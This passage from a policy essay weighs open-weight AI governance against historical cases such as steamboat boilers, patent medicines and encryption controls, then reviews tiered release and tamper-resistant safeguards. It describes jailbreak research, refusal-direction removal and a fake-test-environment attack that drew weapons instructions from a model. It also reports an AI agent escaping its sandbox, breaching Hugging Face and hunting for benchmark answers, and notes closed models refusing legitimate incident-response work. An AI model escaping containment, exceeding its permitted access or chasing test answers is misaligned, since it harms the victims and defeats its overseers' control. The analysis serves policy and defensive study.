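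Projections by Langlois and colleagues imply that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, instead of the 47 that occurred. The yearly gap between projected and actual explosions shrank from about 17 in 1853 to about 4 in 1860. The law may therefore mostly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway, but doing so still prevented more than 80 explosions.

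Not every requirement worked. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how engineers resisted the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury Department introduced under the 1852 act.

Congress took 28 years to pass an effective law after the first bill on boiler explosions reached the House in 1824. Disasters prompted most of the steps toward it. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the second law. That toll is hard to reconcile with the data from Langlois and colleagues, which show 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, although their data don't cover boats elsewhere.

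### Patent medicines

Patent medicines were remedies with secret recipes that makers advertised directly to the public. In the United States before 1906, most labels listed no ingredients and carried no warnings, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. Some were harmless, but many contained alcohol or narcotics. Duke University Libraries' *Palatable Poisons* also lists arsenic and mercury as ingredients, and says nobody knows how many people died. Slow poisoning was harder to notice than a steamboat boiler explosion because it could easily look like the illness the patient already had.

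Newspapers were well placed to warn the public, but many depended on the makers' advertising. After North Dakota passed a limited disclosure law, members of the makers' trade association voted to withdraw their advertisements from every newspaper in the state, according to the University of Toledo Libraries. In the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, press coverage keeps AI developers honest, and readers pay for the investigations. The press is a much weaker regulator when it depends on money from the companies it should investigate.

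Some journalists did expose the trade, and Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906. But *Part I*, a history of the law by the US Food and Drug Administration, credits the final push to a novel about a different industry, Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which described conditions in meat-packing plants.

The 1906 law dealt mainly with dishonesty. Makers had to name dangerous or addictive ingredients on labels but not in advertisements, and they could not make false or misleading claims. FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981) explains that the government could take illegal products to court, but that the law set few positive requirements for makers.

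About thirty years later, more than 100 people died after taking the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous liquid. A label naming the liquid would have helped only buyers who knew it was poisonous. In 1938, the year after these deaths and 32 years after it had required honest labels, Congress required makers to prove scientifically that a new drug was safe before selling it, as the National Library of Medicine recounts.

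*A normal market* (Leeson, 2022), however, argues that sellers of patent medicines in England between about 1750 and 1830 mostly weren't deceiving anyone, because they, their customers and the medical profession believed the same false theories. Leeson compared the ingredients of more than 180 patent medicines with what medical professionals dispensed, and studied 720 newspaper advertisements for 323 medicines. Both the ingredients and the advertised claims were consistent with the professional medicine of the time. Ordinary people could also learn much of what doctors knew from popular medical guides, one of which had sold nearly one copy for every 100 people in Great Britain by 1805.

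If buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, the lemons problem doesn't arise, and making sellers disclose what they know achieves little. Leeson's evidence comes from another country and an earlier period, so it doesn't show that the American trade was free of this problem. An American maker with a secret recipe knew whether the bottle contained opium, but the buyer didn't.

His distinction is still useful for AI. A disclosure rule would help users when a developer hides a failed safety test, but not when the developer itself doesn't know what its model can do. Finding that out takes research, like the boiler experiments in the quarry.

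Regulation can also serve the people who ask for it. *Regulating Quack Medicine* argues that health professionals in late nineteenth-century England lobbied for a monopoly on selling "poisonous" medicines to protect their incomes from cheaper competitors. The rules may also have protected patients. Closed AI companies would similarly gain customers from restrictions on open models, whether or not those restrictions made anyone safer.

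### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the United States, it was almost entirely a government tool until the 1970s. Then academics with government research grants invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. This was useful to businesses that were starting to use computer networks.

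The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that other countries would start using strong encryption too. Vermeer says the NSA tried and failed to stop the research grants. It then warned the organisers of a symposium that their event would violate arms export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. The NSA had more success when it began discussing the problem publicly in 1979. Academics accepted that some national security review of their research was legitimate, and the NSA accepted limits on it.

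This agreement gradually broke down. Over the next two decades, the government treated encryption products as munitions. Companies couldn't export products above a certain strength unless a key was reserved that would let the authorities decrypt messages. Meanwhile, banks, online shops and health care providers came to depend on encryption, and American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors without such restrictions. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. New legislation and free speech cases also weakened the controls, and the government dropped most of them within a few years.

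Vermeer thinks the controls probably limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, but that determined users could still get it. Those were probably the users the security agencies worried about most. Commey's model predicts this pattern when sophisticated adversaries find substitutes more easily than everyone else. The controls also slowed the adoption of encryption inside the United States, leaving American computer systems less secure.

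Some of the damage outlasted the controls. To comply with them, companies and standards bodies had included weak, "export-grade" encryption as an option, and it stayed in some standards after it was no longer needed. Researchers found security flaws connected with it as late as 2015 and again in 2023, when the flaw was in a radio standard that public safety organisations use. Developers can't recall a released model, but a bad restriction can also leave faults that are hard to remove.

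Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any rule that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. The case supports this less strongly than it first appears. He says the rules failed because software is hard to control and because government and industry no longer agreed on what the rules were for. Both problems existed at the same time, so the case can't show how well the rules would have worked with industry's support.

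The public also had good reason to want encryption to spread, because it protects the people who use it. They have much less reason to want the spread of an image model that someone has altered to make fake nude images of classmates. As Vermeer acknowledges, the national security risks from encryption were also probably smaller than those people are considering for AI. A control that determined adversaries can evade may still be worth having if it stops enough casual misuse and burdens ordinary users little, whereas the encryption controls burdened them heavily.

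### The early Internet and genetic engineering

The early Internet developed under very few restrictions. The US government paid for the initial research and the first networks, but engineers worked out the technical standards through open discussion. By 1995, the government had turned over its main network to private companies. Vermeer suggests that this may be a best case for governance led by the private sector. But it was not a pure free market, since the government was the main funder and an important early customer.

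It also helped that nobody saw the Internet as a threat to human safety at first. The designers thought about privacy and information security, but the more serious dangers came later, when people connected critical infrastructure to the network. By then, the basic design was difficult to change. Vermeer uses this to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma: the effects of a technology are hard to foresee while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they are clear, changing it is difficult. A different early design for the system that turns website names into network addresses, for example, might have made censorship harder.

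AI developers have had more warning, as geneticists did in the early 1970s. Geneticists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes could cause cancer in people. Leading researchers voluntarily stopped some experiments, and a committee asked scientists around the world to do the same. According to an account that Vermeer cites, every academic and industrial laboratory observed the pause. In 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that research could resume under specific restrictions, and US guidelines reflected their recommendations the same year.

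Asilomar shows that many independent parties can hold back together, even across Cold War divisions. But the researchers involved were a fairly small group who mostly agreed about the risks, and they were discussing a temporary pause in certain experiments rather than giving up a profitable product.

Restraint failed when the issue was more divisive. By 2013, scientists had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a much more precise tool for editing DNA, and some soon called for a moratorium on using it to change human embryos. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies from edited embryos. He had violated Chinese regulations, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other researchers knew about his work but did not stop it. This closely resembles the unilateralist's curse, because one scientist went ahead despite many others' public warnings, and the children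 can pass the changes on to their descendants.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Case | Who bore the harm | What people could not see | Whether anyone could recall it | Where control was possible | What changed the outcome, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Passengers and crew | The state of the boiler and the engineer's skill | Yes, inspectors could order repairs | Boat licences and inspections | Better machinery and the 1852 law, 28 years after the first bill |
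| American patent medicines | Buyers | The ingredients, and often the damage | Only bottles that nobody had used yet | Makers, labels and shipments between states | Press exposure, then laws in 1906 and 1938 |
| Strong encryption | Intelligence agencies when it spread; users and US software companies when the government restricted it | Whether a product allowed weak encryption | No | Companies' exports, but not published code | Business demand, legislation and court cases, over about 20 years |
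| Early Internet | Few people at first | The risks that later uses would create | Not once people depended on its standards | Funding, standards and physical networks | Public money and open standards, over more than 20 years |
| Combining DNA from different organisms | The public, if a dangerous microbe had escaped | Whether modified microbes could cause disease | Not after an escape | Laboratories | A voluntary pause and agreed restrictions, within a few years |

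Building another steamboat required a shipyard, and every boat had to stop where an inspector could find it. An AI model is much more like encryption software, because anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. The largest open models fall in between, since running them takes specialised chips, which are physical goods that governments can track. Vermeer warns that hardware controls may stop working if people can create dangerous models on general-purpose computers. These controls are already of little use against smaller altered models that run on a laptop.

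Steamboats also wore out. In the data from Langlois and colleagues, the average age of the western fleet stayed between 3 and about 3.5 years, so a safer design could spread through most of the fleet fairly quickly as owners replaced their boats. Model files don't wear out, so an old model with weak safeguards can stay in use indefinitely.

The steamboat and medicine reforms took decades, but open models catch up with the best closed models within months, and altered copies can appear within days. Congress took 14 years to replace the steamboat law of 1838. If it took as long to correct a weak AI law, people would have stopped using most of the models that the original law covered. The voluntary pause in genetics is a better guide to how fast people would have to act, but it depended on a degree of agreement that AI developers don't have.

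Inspectors could learn a lot about a boiler by filling it with water under pressure, because the main question was whether the metal would hold. AI models have no equivalent test. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan an attack, and it may refuse a request in one wording and comply in another. The drug law of 1938 is a closer comparison, since drugs can also have unexpected effects. But a drug maker can test a product for the illness it is meant to treat, while an open-weight developer can't know what people will use its model for.

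The *Moselle* explosion and the sulfanilamide medicine each killed between 100 and 200 people. Congress responded with the 1838 boiler law and the 1938 drug law. These disasters were small enough for society to recover and learn from them. Waiting for a disaster before regulating would be a much worse policy for AI if the first disaster could kill far more people.

Researchers disagree about whether the risks of AI could lead to strong agreement on how to govern it. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios for an AI catastrophe lacked the detail of those for nuclear war, and he doubted that speculative or ambiguous risks could produce such agreement. But geneticists in the 1970s agreed to act on a danger before anyone had seen it cause harm. The danger was specific, and they could reduce it by changing how they ran their experiments. Worry about a specific AI ability, such as designing a toxin,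 is more likely to lead to that kind of agreement than a general fear of AI.

People's ability to defend themselves also varied. A steamboat passenger could do nothing about a weak boiler, whereas encryption is a defence, so restricting it left people more exposed. Open models resemble encryption when security teams use them to find and fix flaws in their own software, but they are more like a poison when someone uses them to make sexual images of a classmate, because giving her the same model wouldn't protect her. A single analogy for all open models would therefore be misleading.

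Steamboat owners also shared in the losses from explosions, which could destroy their boats and kill their crews, so they had strong reasons to want safer boilers even without a law. Patent medicine makers had weaker reasons, since poisoning a customer did them little harm unless somebody noticed. Many AI developers have weaker reasons still, because outsiders bear much of the harm. The steady improvement of steamboats before 1852 is therefore a reason to hope that developers will reduce AI failures that hurt their own customers, such as bad medical advice, but a much weaker reason to hope that they will reduce fraud, hacking and deepfakes.

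### Which mechanisms the cases support

The history of steamboats partly supports the claim that competition weakens safety. Crews kept up steam at the dock to save time, and owners may have supported licensing partly because rivals could undercut them by hiring unqualified engineers. But explosions per mile fell over the whole period before the 1852 law, even though competitive pressure continued. So competition can discourage particular precautions without making the whole market more dangerous.

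American patent medicines are the best evidence that dangerous products can stay on the market for decades when buyers can't judge them. Nobody measured how dangerous the average bottle was from year to year, so this case doesn't show that quality kept falling, as it does in Akerlof's used-car example. English patent medicines suggest that bad products can also survive because everyone is equally mistaken about them. Neither case provides much evidence about long supply chains in which information is lost at each handover.

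The steamboat record offers a rough test of the idea that safety suffers when many people share responsibility. Langlois and colleagues expected boats with fewer owners to be better supervised. The share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 percent in 1830 to nearly 32 percent in 1840, then fell to 14 percent in 1860. Boilers became much safer during the 1830s, so shared ownership evidently didn't prevent improvement, although boats with fewer owners may still have been safer.

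The spread of encryption supports the claim that nobody can withdraw software once it is widely available, but it also made banking, shopping and communication more secure, so it doesn't show that irreversible releases make an ecosystem worse. The birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 is better evidence of harm from a single irreversible decision. Such decisions aren't inevitable just because many people could make them, as scientists showed when they paused some recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference.

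The early Internet became more useful for decades while engineers shared their work freely, which is evidence against a general claim that open systems degrade. It is weaker evidence about safety, because there was little danger at the start.

Steamboats offer little evidence that selection degrades a technology over time. Builders copied and adapted a common engine design, and the result was mostly safer boats, presumably in part because everyone could see when a boiler exploded. People who copy an AI model seldom learn what harm it has done elsewhere, so they may not favour safer models in the same way.

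None of these five cases has a close parallel to strangers removing a product's safeguards and giving away perfect copies, or to AI agents from different developers causing harm together. Evidence about those mechanisms has to come from AI itself.

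## How openness can reduce harm over time

Supporters of open models think that accounts of degradation leave out how an open ecosystem repairs itself. The same people who copy and modify models can also find flaws in them, use the models for defence, and keep any one company from controlling the technology. If these efforts grow along with the ecosystem, harm could fall even while old mistakes continue to circulate.

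### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). On 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to restrict open weights.

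The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many independent researchers will find and fix more flaws than one company can, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They give no example of a flaw that anyone found or fixed because a model's weights were public.

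Most of the signatories also stand to gain from open models. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) reports that 35 companies signed at first, and the list had grown to about 270 by August. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open models run on, Fireworks and Together AI charge customers for running them, and DoorDash saves money by using them. OpenAI and Google signed too, although they earn far more from closed models. These interests don't make the signatories' arguments wrong, but the number of signatories adds little to the evidence for those arguments.

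Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign. In a post Anthropic published a few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever wanting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, both of which would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors.

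Amodei agrees with the signatories about cost, competition and customers' control. But he disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Evidence could settle these disagreements.

### Flaws that outsiders found

Some research on safeguards would have been impossible without public weights. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request. They used the weights of small open models to calculate how each change to a string would affect the models' answers, and kept the changes that made compliance more likely. Many of the resulting strings, which looked like gibberish, also worked on closed models, including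 ChatGPT. Companies therefore learned about a weakness in their own products from research on other developers' open models.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal activity of 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on one pattern in each. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. The finding helps explain why trained refusals are so fragile, which anyone trying to build better ones needs to know. People who wanted to remove refusals could also use it immediately, and it is the basis of abliteration, the method behind many of the altered models on Hugging Face.

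In a third case, the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to respond as if it were running in a safe test environment, and the model then gave instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. It also wrote a second set of instructions for an assistant with even fewer limits. Mindgard reported the flaw to Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the story. The attack worked by interfering with the model's written instructions, so it may not have required access to the weights.

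Scrutiny reduces harm only if someone finds the flaw, the developer fixes it, and users install the fix. As a hypothetical example, suppose outsiders find 80 percent of an open model's serious flaws, its developer fixes half of those, and half of the users install each fix. On average, a user is then protected from 20 percent of the flaws. With a closed model, outsiders might find only 40 percent, but if the company fixes 90 percent of those on its own servers, every user is protected from 36 percent. The open model does better, at about 58 percent, if its developer also fixes 90 percent of the reported flaws and 80 percent of users install the fixes. In this example, finding more flaws doesn't make the open model safer unless enough of them are fixed and enough users install the fixes.

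Open-source software, the signatories' main precedent, is often repaired well because users want their software to be secure. Users also want a fix when an AI model leaks their data, but a user who wants a model's help committing a crime has no reason to want that behavior fixed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of defence with an open model began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its closed models could attack computer systems, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off its usual filters (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging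 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never planned to release.

Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The attacking agent worked from a computing environment it had taken over, which a customer of another company had left unsecured. It abused Hugging Face's system for processing uploaded datasets, first to read passwords and other secrets from one of Hugging Face's machines and then to run its own code. It then moved into Hugging Face's internal network.

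Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was already using AI to sort through security alerts. To find out what the agent had done, the response team had to give a model large amounts of real attack code. The first models the team tried ran on their providers' servers and blocked these requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models.

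The team switched to Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials or attack data had to leave the company. The model helped the team decode most of the encrypted attack code and do work in hours that would usually have taken days. The investigation found that the only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the benchmark and a similar benchmark.

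This is good evidence that an open model can do defensive work that closed models refuse, but weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 helped the team understand the attack, but the alert came from a monitoring system whose underlying model Hugging Face hasn't identified. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has plenty of expertise, the hardware to run a large model, and a business built on open AI. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission", which is also why criminals value them.

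A closed provider could solve much of the problem by checking who its customers are. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models' cyber abilities. If Hugging Face had been in such a programme beforehand, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, though it would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face writes that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

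The attack also weakens the assumption that private weights keep a model's abilities contained. Nobody had stolen or published the research model, and no criminal was directing it. According to a Reuters report cited by Forlini, OpenAI didn't realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

### Many developers instead of a few

If a few companies control the best AI, government intervention, a security failure or a policy change at one of them can affect everyone who depends on it. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. No government can do that to a model people already run on their own computers. But the administration acted because it had received reports of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. Open weights would have protected customers from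 the block, and they would also have let anyone keep using a model whose safeguards could be bypassed.

Another argument for having many AI systems is that reliable ones could help people contain any they fail to control. Suppose that each powerful system has a 90 percent chance of reliably doing what people want. If there is only one, the chance that it goes wrong is 10 percent, and nothing of similar ability can oppose it. If there are ten, and they succeed or fail independently, at least one will almost certainly be reliable, but the chance that at least one goes wrong rises to about 65 percent. Supporters of a world with many AI systems accept this risk, along with the danger that competing developers will rush. Their case depends on whether nine reliable systems can stop one that goes wrong. That may be possible if it is trying to take over computer networks, but it is much less likely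 if it has already helped someone release a biological virus.

The systems also have to be independent. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, warns that when many applications rely on the same model, attackers can exploit its flaws in all of them. It cites the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Open models can have this problem too. The many derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, may share weaknesses inherited from a few base models. A large number of developers fine-tuning the same model therefore provides less protection than a much smaller number training their own.

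Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, thinks power is also shifting to the software around a model, which determines what the model can remember and do. If a company owns that software and a customer's stored data, the customer may find it hard to leave even if the underlying model is free. He advises developers to keep their data in a portable form and have a second model ready.

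### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the most general argument for relying on adaptation. They predict that AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet, and that people will remain in control of it. They want governments to focus on strengthening society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it (resilience) rather than on restricting who can obtain powerful AI (nonproliferation).

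A model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email may be an advertisement or part of a fraud, and the model receives only the request to write it. A model strict enough to prevent the fraud would also refuse to write the advertisement. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and whichever model the criminal used.

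Kapoor and Narayanan also think nonproliferation would fail in practice. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become steadily harsher. A society that relied on them would be badly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights or found a cheaper way to train one. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they estimate that the best closed models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available.

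Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches automatically for security flaws. Anyone could download these tools, which for years have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems and could fix what they found. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions of this kind were painful. In the early days of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

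Krikorian makes the related point that a company can cut off only its own customers, but overstates it by claiming that the people Amodei worries about were never customers. Some dangerous people do use closed services, perhaps because these services are better or easier to use, and a provider can catch some of them. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

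How well resilience works depends on how long each defence takes. If new methods of attack appear at a steady rate of r per year, and society needs d years to build a defence against each one, the average number without a defence is

r × d

If two new methods appear each year and each takes three months to deal with, an average of 0.5 methods remain unaddressed at any time. If each takes four years, the average is 8. In both cases the number eventually stops growing, so the ecosystem isn't degrading in this respect, but a society in the second case is in much more danger. If defenders can handle only one of the two new methods each year, the backlog grows indefinitely.

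If defenders get access to each new capability six months before everyone else, the three-month defences are ready in time, so the first average falls from 0.5 to 0. The second falls only from 8 to 7. A short delay is therefore most useful against attacks that defenders can deal with quickly, such as those that exploit software flaws, provided that defenders have access during the delay and use it. Against slower problems, a delay has to last for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone could enforce a delay that long.

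In his main example, Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Kapoor and Narayanan reply to this kind of concern that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on those now, without waiting for a vaccine, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. But Amodei is imagining an attacker who uses widely available materials, which screening might not catch. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI-assisted attackers would still need something that suppliers can control. If they wouldn't, resilience offers little protection from the first attack, and the case for withholding the model becomes much stronger.

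Resilience also has to reach the people who need it. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. They blame a shortage of public investment on the federal government's difficulty in passing laws, allocating money and coordinating agencies. The case for open models is weaker where it depends on strong public defences that don't exist. Some victims have no defence to invest in, such as a person whose classmates make sexual images of her.

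Some supporters of the policy don't accept the reasoning behind it. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can differ from earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually at first. It still supports rapid work on defence, because AI's unusual power makes falling behind attackers more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that encouraging open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend doing so cautiously and being ready to change course, although a government that did change course could stop only future releases.

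### Whether the ecosystem closes first

These corrective forces all depend on developers continuing to publish strong models, and they might stop for commercial reasons before the ecosystem has had time to degrade or improve. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, sees signs of this. Meta, once the best-known publisher of open models, kept the weights of Muse Spark private. Alibaba has released more of its models first, or only, through its own paid service. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. DeepSeek, however, loosened its terms.

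Developers have a financial reason to close their models. According to Mozilla figures that Krikorian cites, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4 percent of the money, or roughly one twelfth as much as closed models for the same amount of work. Training is expensive, and a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from the companies that use it most. Some developers accept this because they sell chips or cloud services, or because they want to weaken a competitor, but those reasons can disappear.

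Alderson's evidence is a few companies' decisions, and a stricter licence or a delayed release isn't the same as closing. Moonshot followed K2.6 with the much stronger Kimi K3, also with open weights, and Zhipu published GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay. In 2026, open models were still only months behind the frontier. If the ecosystem is closing, that gap should widen, and the share of the strongest models with downloadable weights should fall.

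Ending open releases would not remove the risks from models already published, including altered ones, because they would remain available. Defenders who depend on open models would stop getting better ones. Prices would probably rise too. Alderson compares open models to generic drugs, which limit what the makers of branded drugs can charge.

If the companies with the most to lose from a scandal were the first to stop releasing open models, and less careful ones continued, the average new open model would have weaker safeguards even though no developer had weakened its own.

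## Rules and safeguards before release

Rules that bind every developer before release could stop less careful developers from publishing models that others withhold. They would work only if testers can recognise a dangerous model and the rules apply to the people who would publish it.

### Tiered release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose several levels of access instead of a choice between open and closed. They wrote the proposal for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Evaluators would first test what a model can do in specific threat scenarios, such as helping someone attack a power grid or make a chemical weapon. The results would then determine how widely the developer may share it:

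| Test result | Who gets access | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Below the safety thresholds | Anyone can download the weights | Nothing |
| Above a threshold, but valuable to science | Vetted researchers can download the weights | Who receives the first copies |
| Above a threshold, with some outside research still worthwhile | Researchers use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving the weights | The weights and each user's access |
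| Too dangerous for any of these | Nobody outside the developer | Everything |

Özcan and colleagues expect that most models could stay fully open. Government safety institutes such as AISI would lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and developers would prepare a plan for staged release. The proposal gives no numerical thresholds and doesn't specify who makes the final decision when an institute and a developer disagree.

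Who decides whether a model can be released also affects competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Published tests run by a public institute would reduce this risk, since a developer that failed could at least challenge the result.

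Vetted downloads have precedents in medicine. Two databases of genetic and health records, dbGaP and UK Biobank, release data only to approved researchers. But one leak is enough to make a model public. If each recipient independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 22 percent with 50 recipients and 92 percent with 500. A sandbox avoids this problem but limits research, because researchers can't take the model apart.

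*Position* (2025) suggests requiring frontier developers to publish small "analog" versions of their closed models for outsiders to study. It cites research in which safety methods developed on small models also worked on large ones. It is plausible that studying small models would also reveal some flaws in large ones, since the attack strings that Zou and colleagues found using small open models also worked on ChatGPT. But testing a small model can't show which dangerous tasks the large one can complete.

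Tiered systems are hardest to make work when a rival releases its model anyway. In May 2025, Anthropic added protections to its closed model Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. The same month, DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1, which according to Özcan and colleagues outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that these benchmarks don't match Anthropic's risk tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous. To address such mismatches, they propose that safety institutes in different countries align their assessments, but this doesn't address a developer whose government doesn't take part.

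Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open models, compares their risks with those of rivals' models before release. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that it published its Inkling models after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. These versions did about as well as other open models on dangerous biology, chemistry and cyber tasks.

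Testing a model with its refusals removed is sensible, because someone will remove them after release. But the test measures only the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available, so each reckless release makes the next one easier to justify. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. Selected defenders could use the model first, then the public under monitoring, and the weights would be released last, if at all. Hosted fine-tuning is an intermediate option in which customers train the model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights, monitors use and can cut off access. Thinking Machines sells this service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it. The service would suit companies that want to adapt a model, unless they have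 to keep their data on their own machines. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

### Safeguards that survive modification

More models could qualify for open release if their safeguards survived fine-tuning. One approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous material, so that an attacker who removes its refusals can get little dangerous information from it.

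*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers first had another model extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8.4 percent of the main training set.

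The strong version of the filter removed every document the program flagged. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training and removed only those it classified as being about dangerous topics. It kept nearly half of them, which lowered the share removed in that phase from 9.4 to 5 percent. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

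O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

However, the models were fairly weak to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues tested them with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, and trained them only until the models trained without filtering could answer about half correctly, compared with a quarter by guessing. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts by reasoning, as Thinking Machines acknowledges.

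A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Filtering and circuit breaking complemented each other, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant documents.

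Other researchers try to make a finished model resist tampering. One method, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. Özcan and colleagues call TAR promising but early-stage. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute to run, and because in two earlier sets of tests it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities. The evidence so far is therefore stronger for filtering, although filtering can't help with models that developers have already trained.

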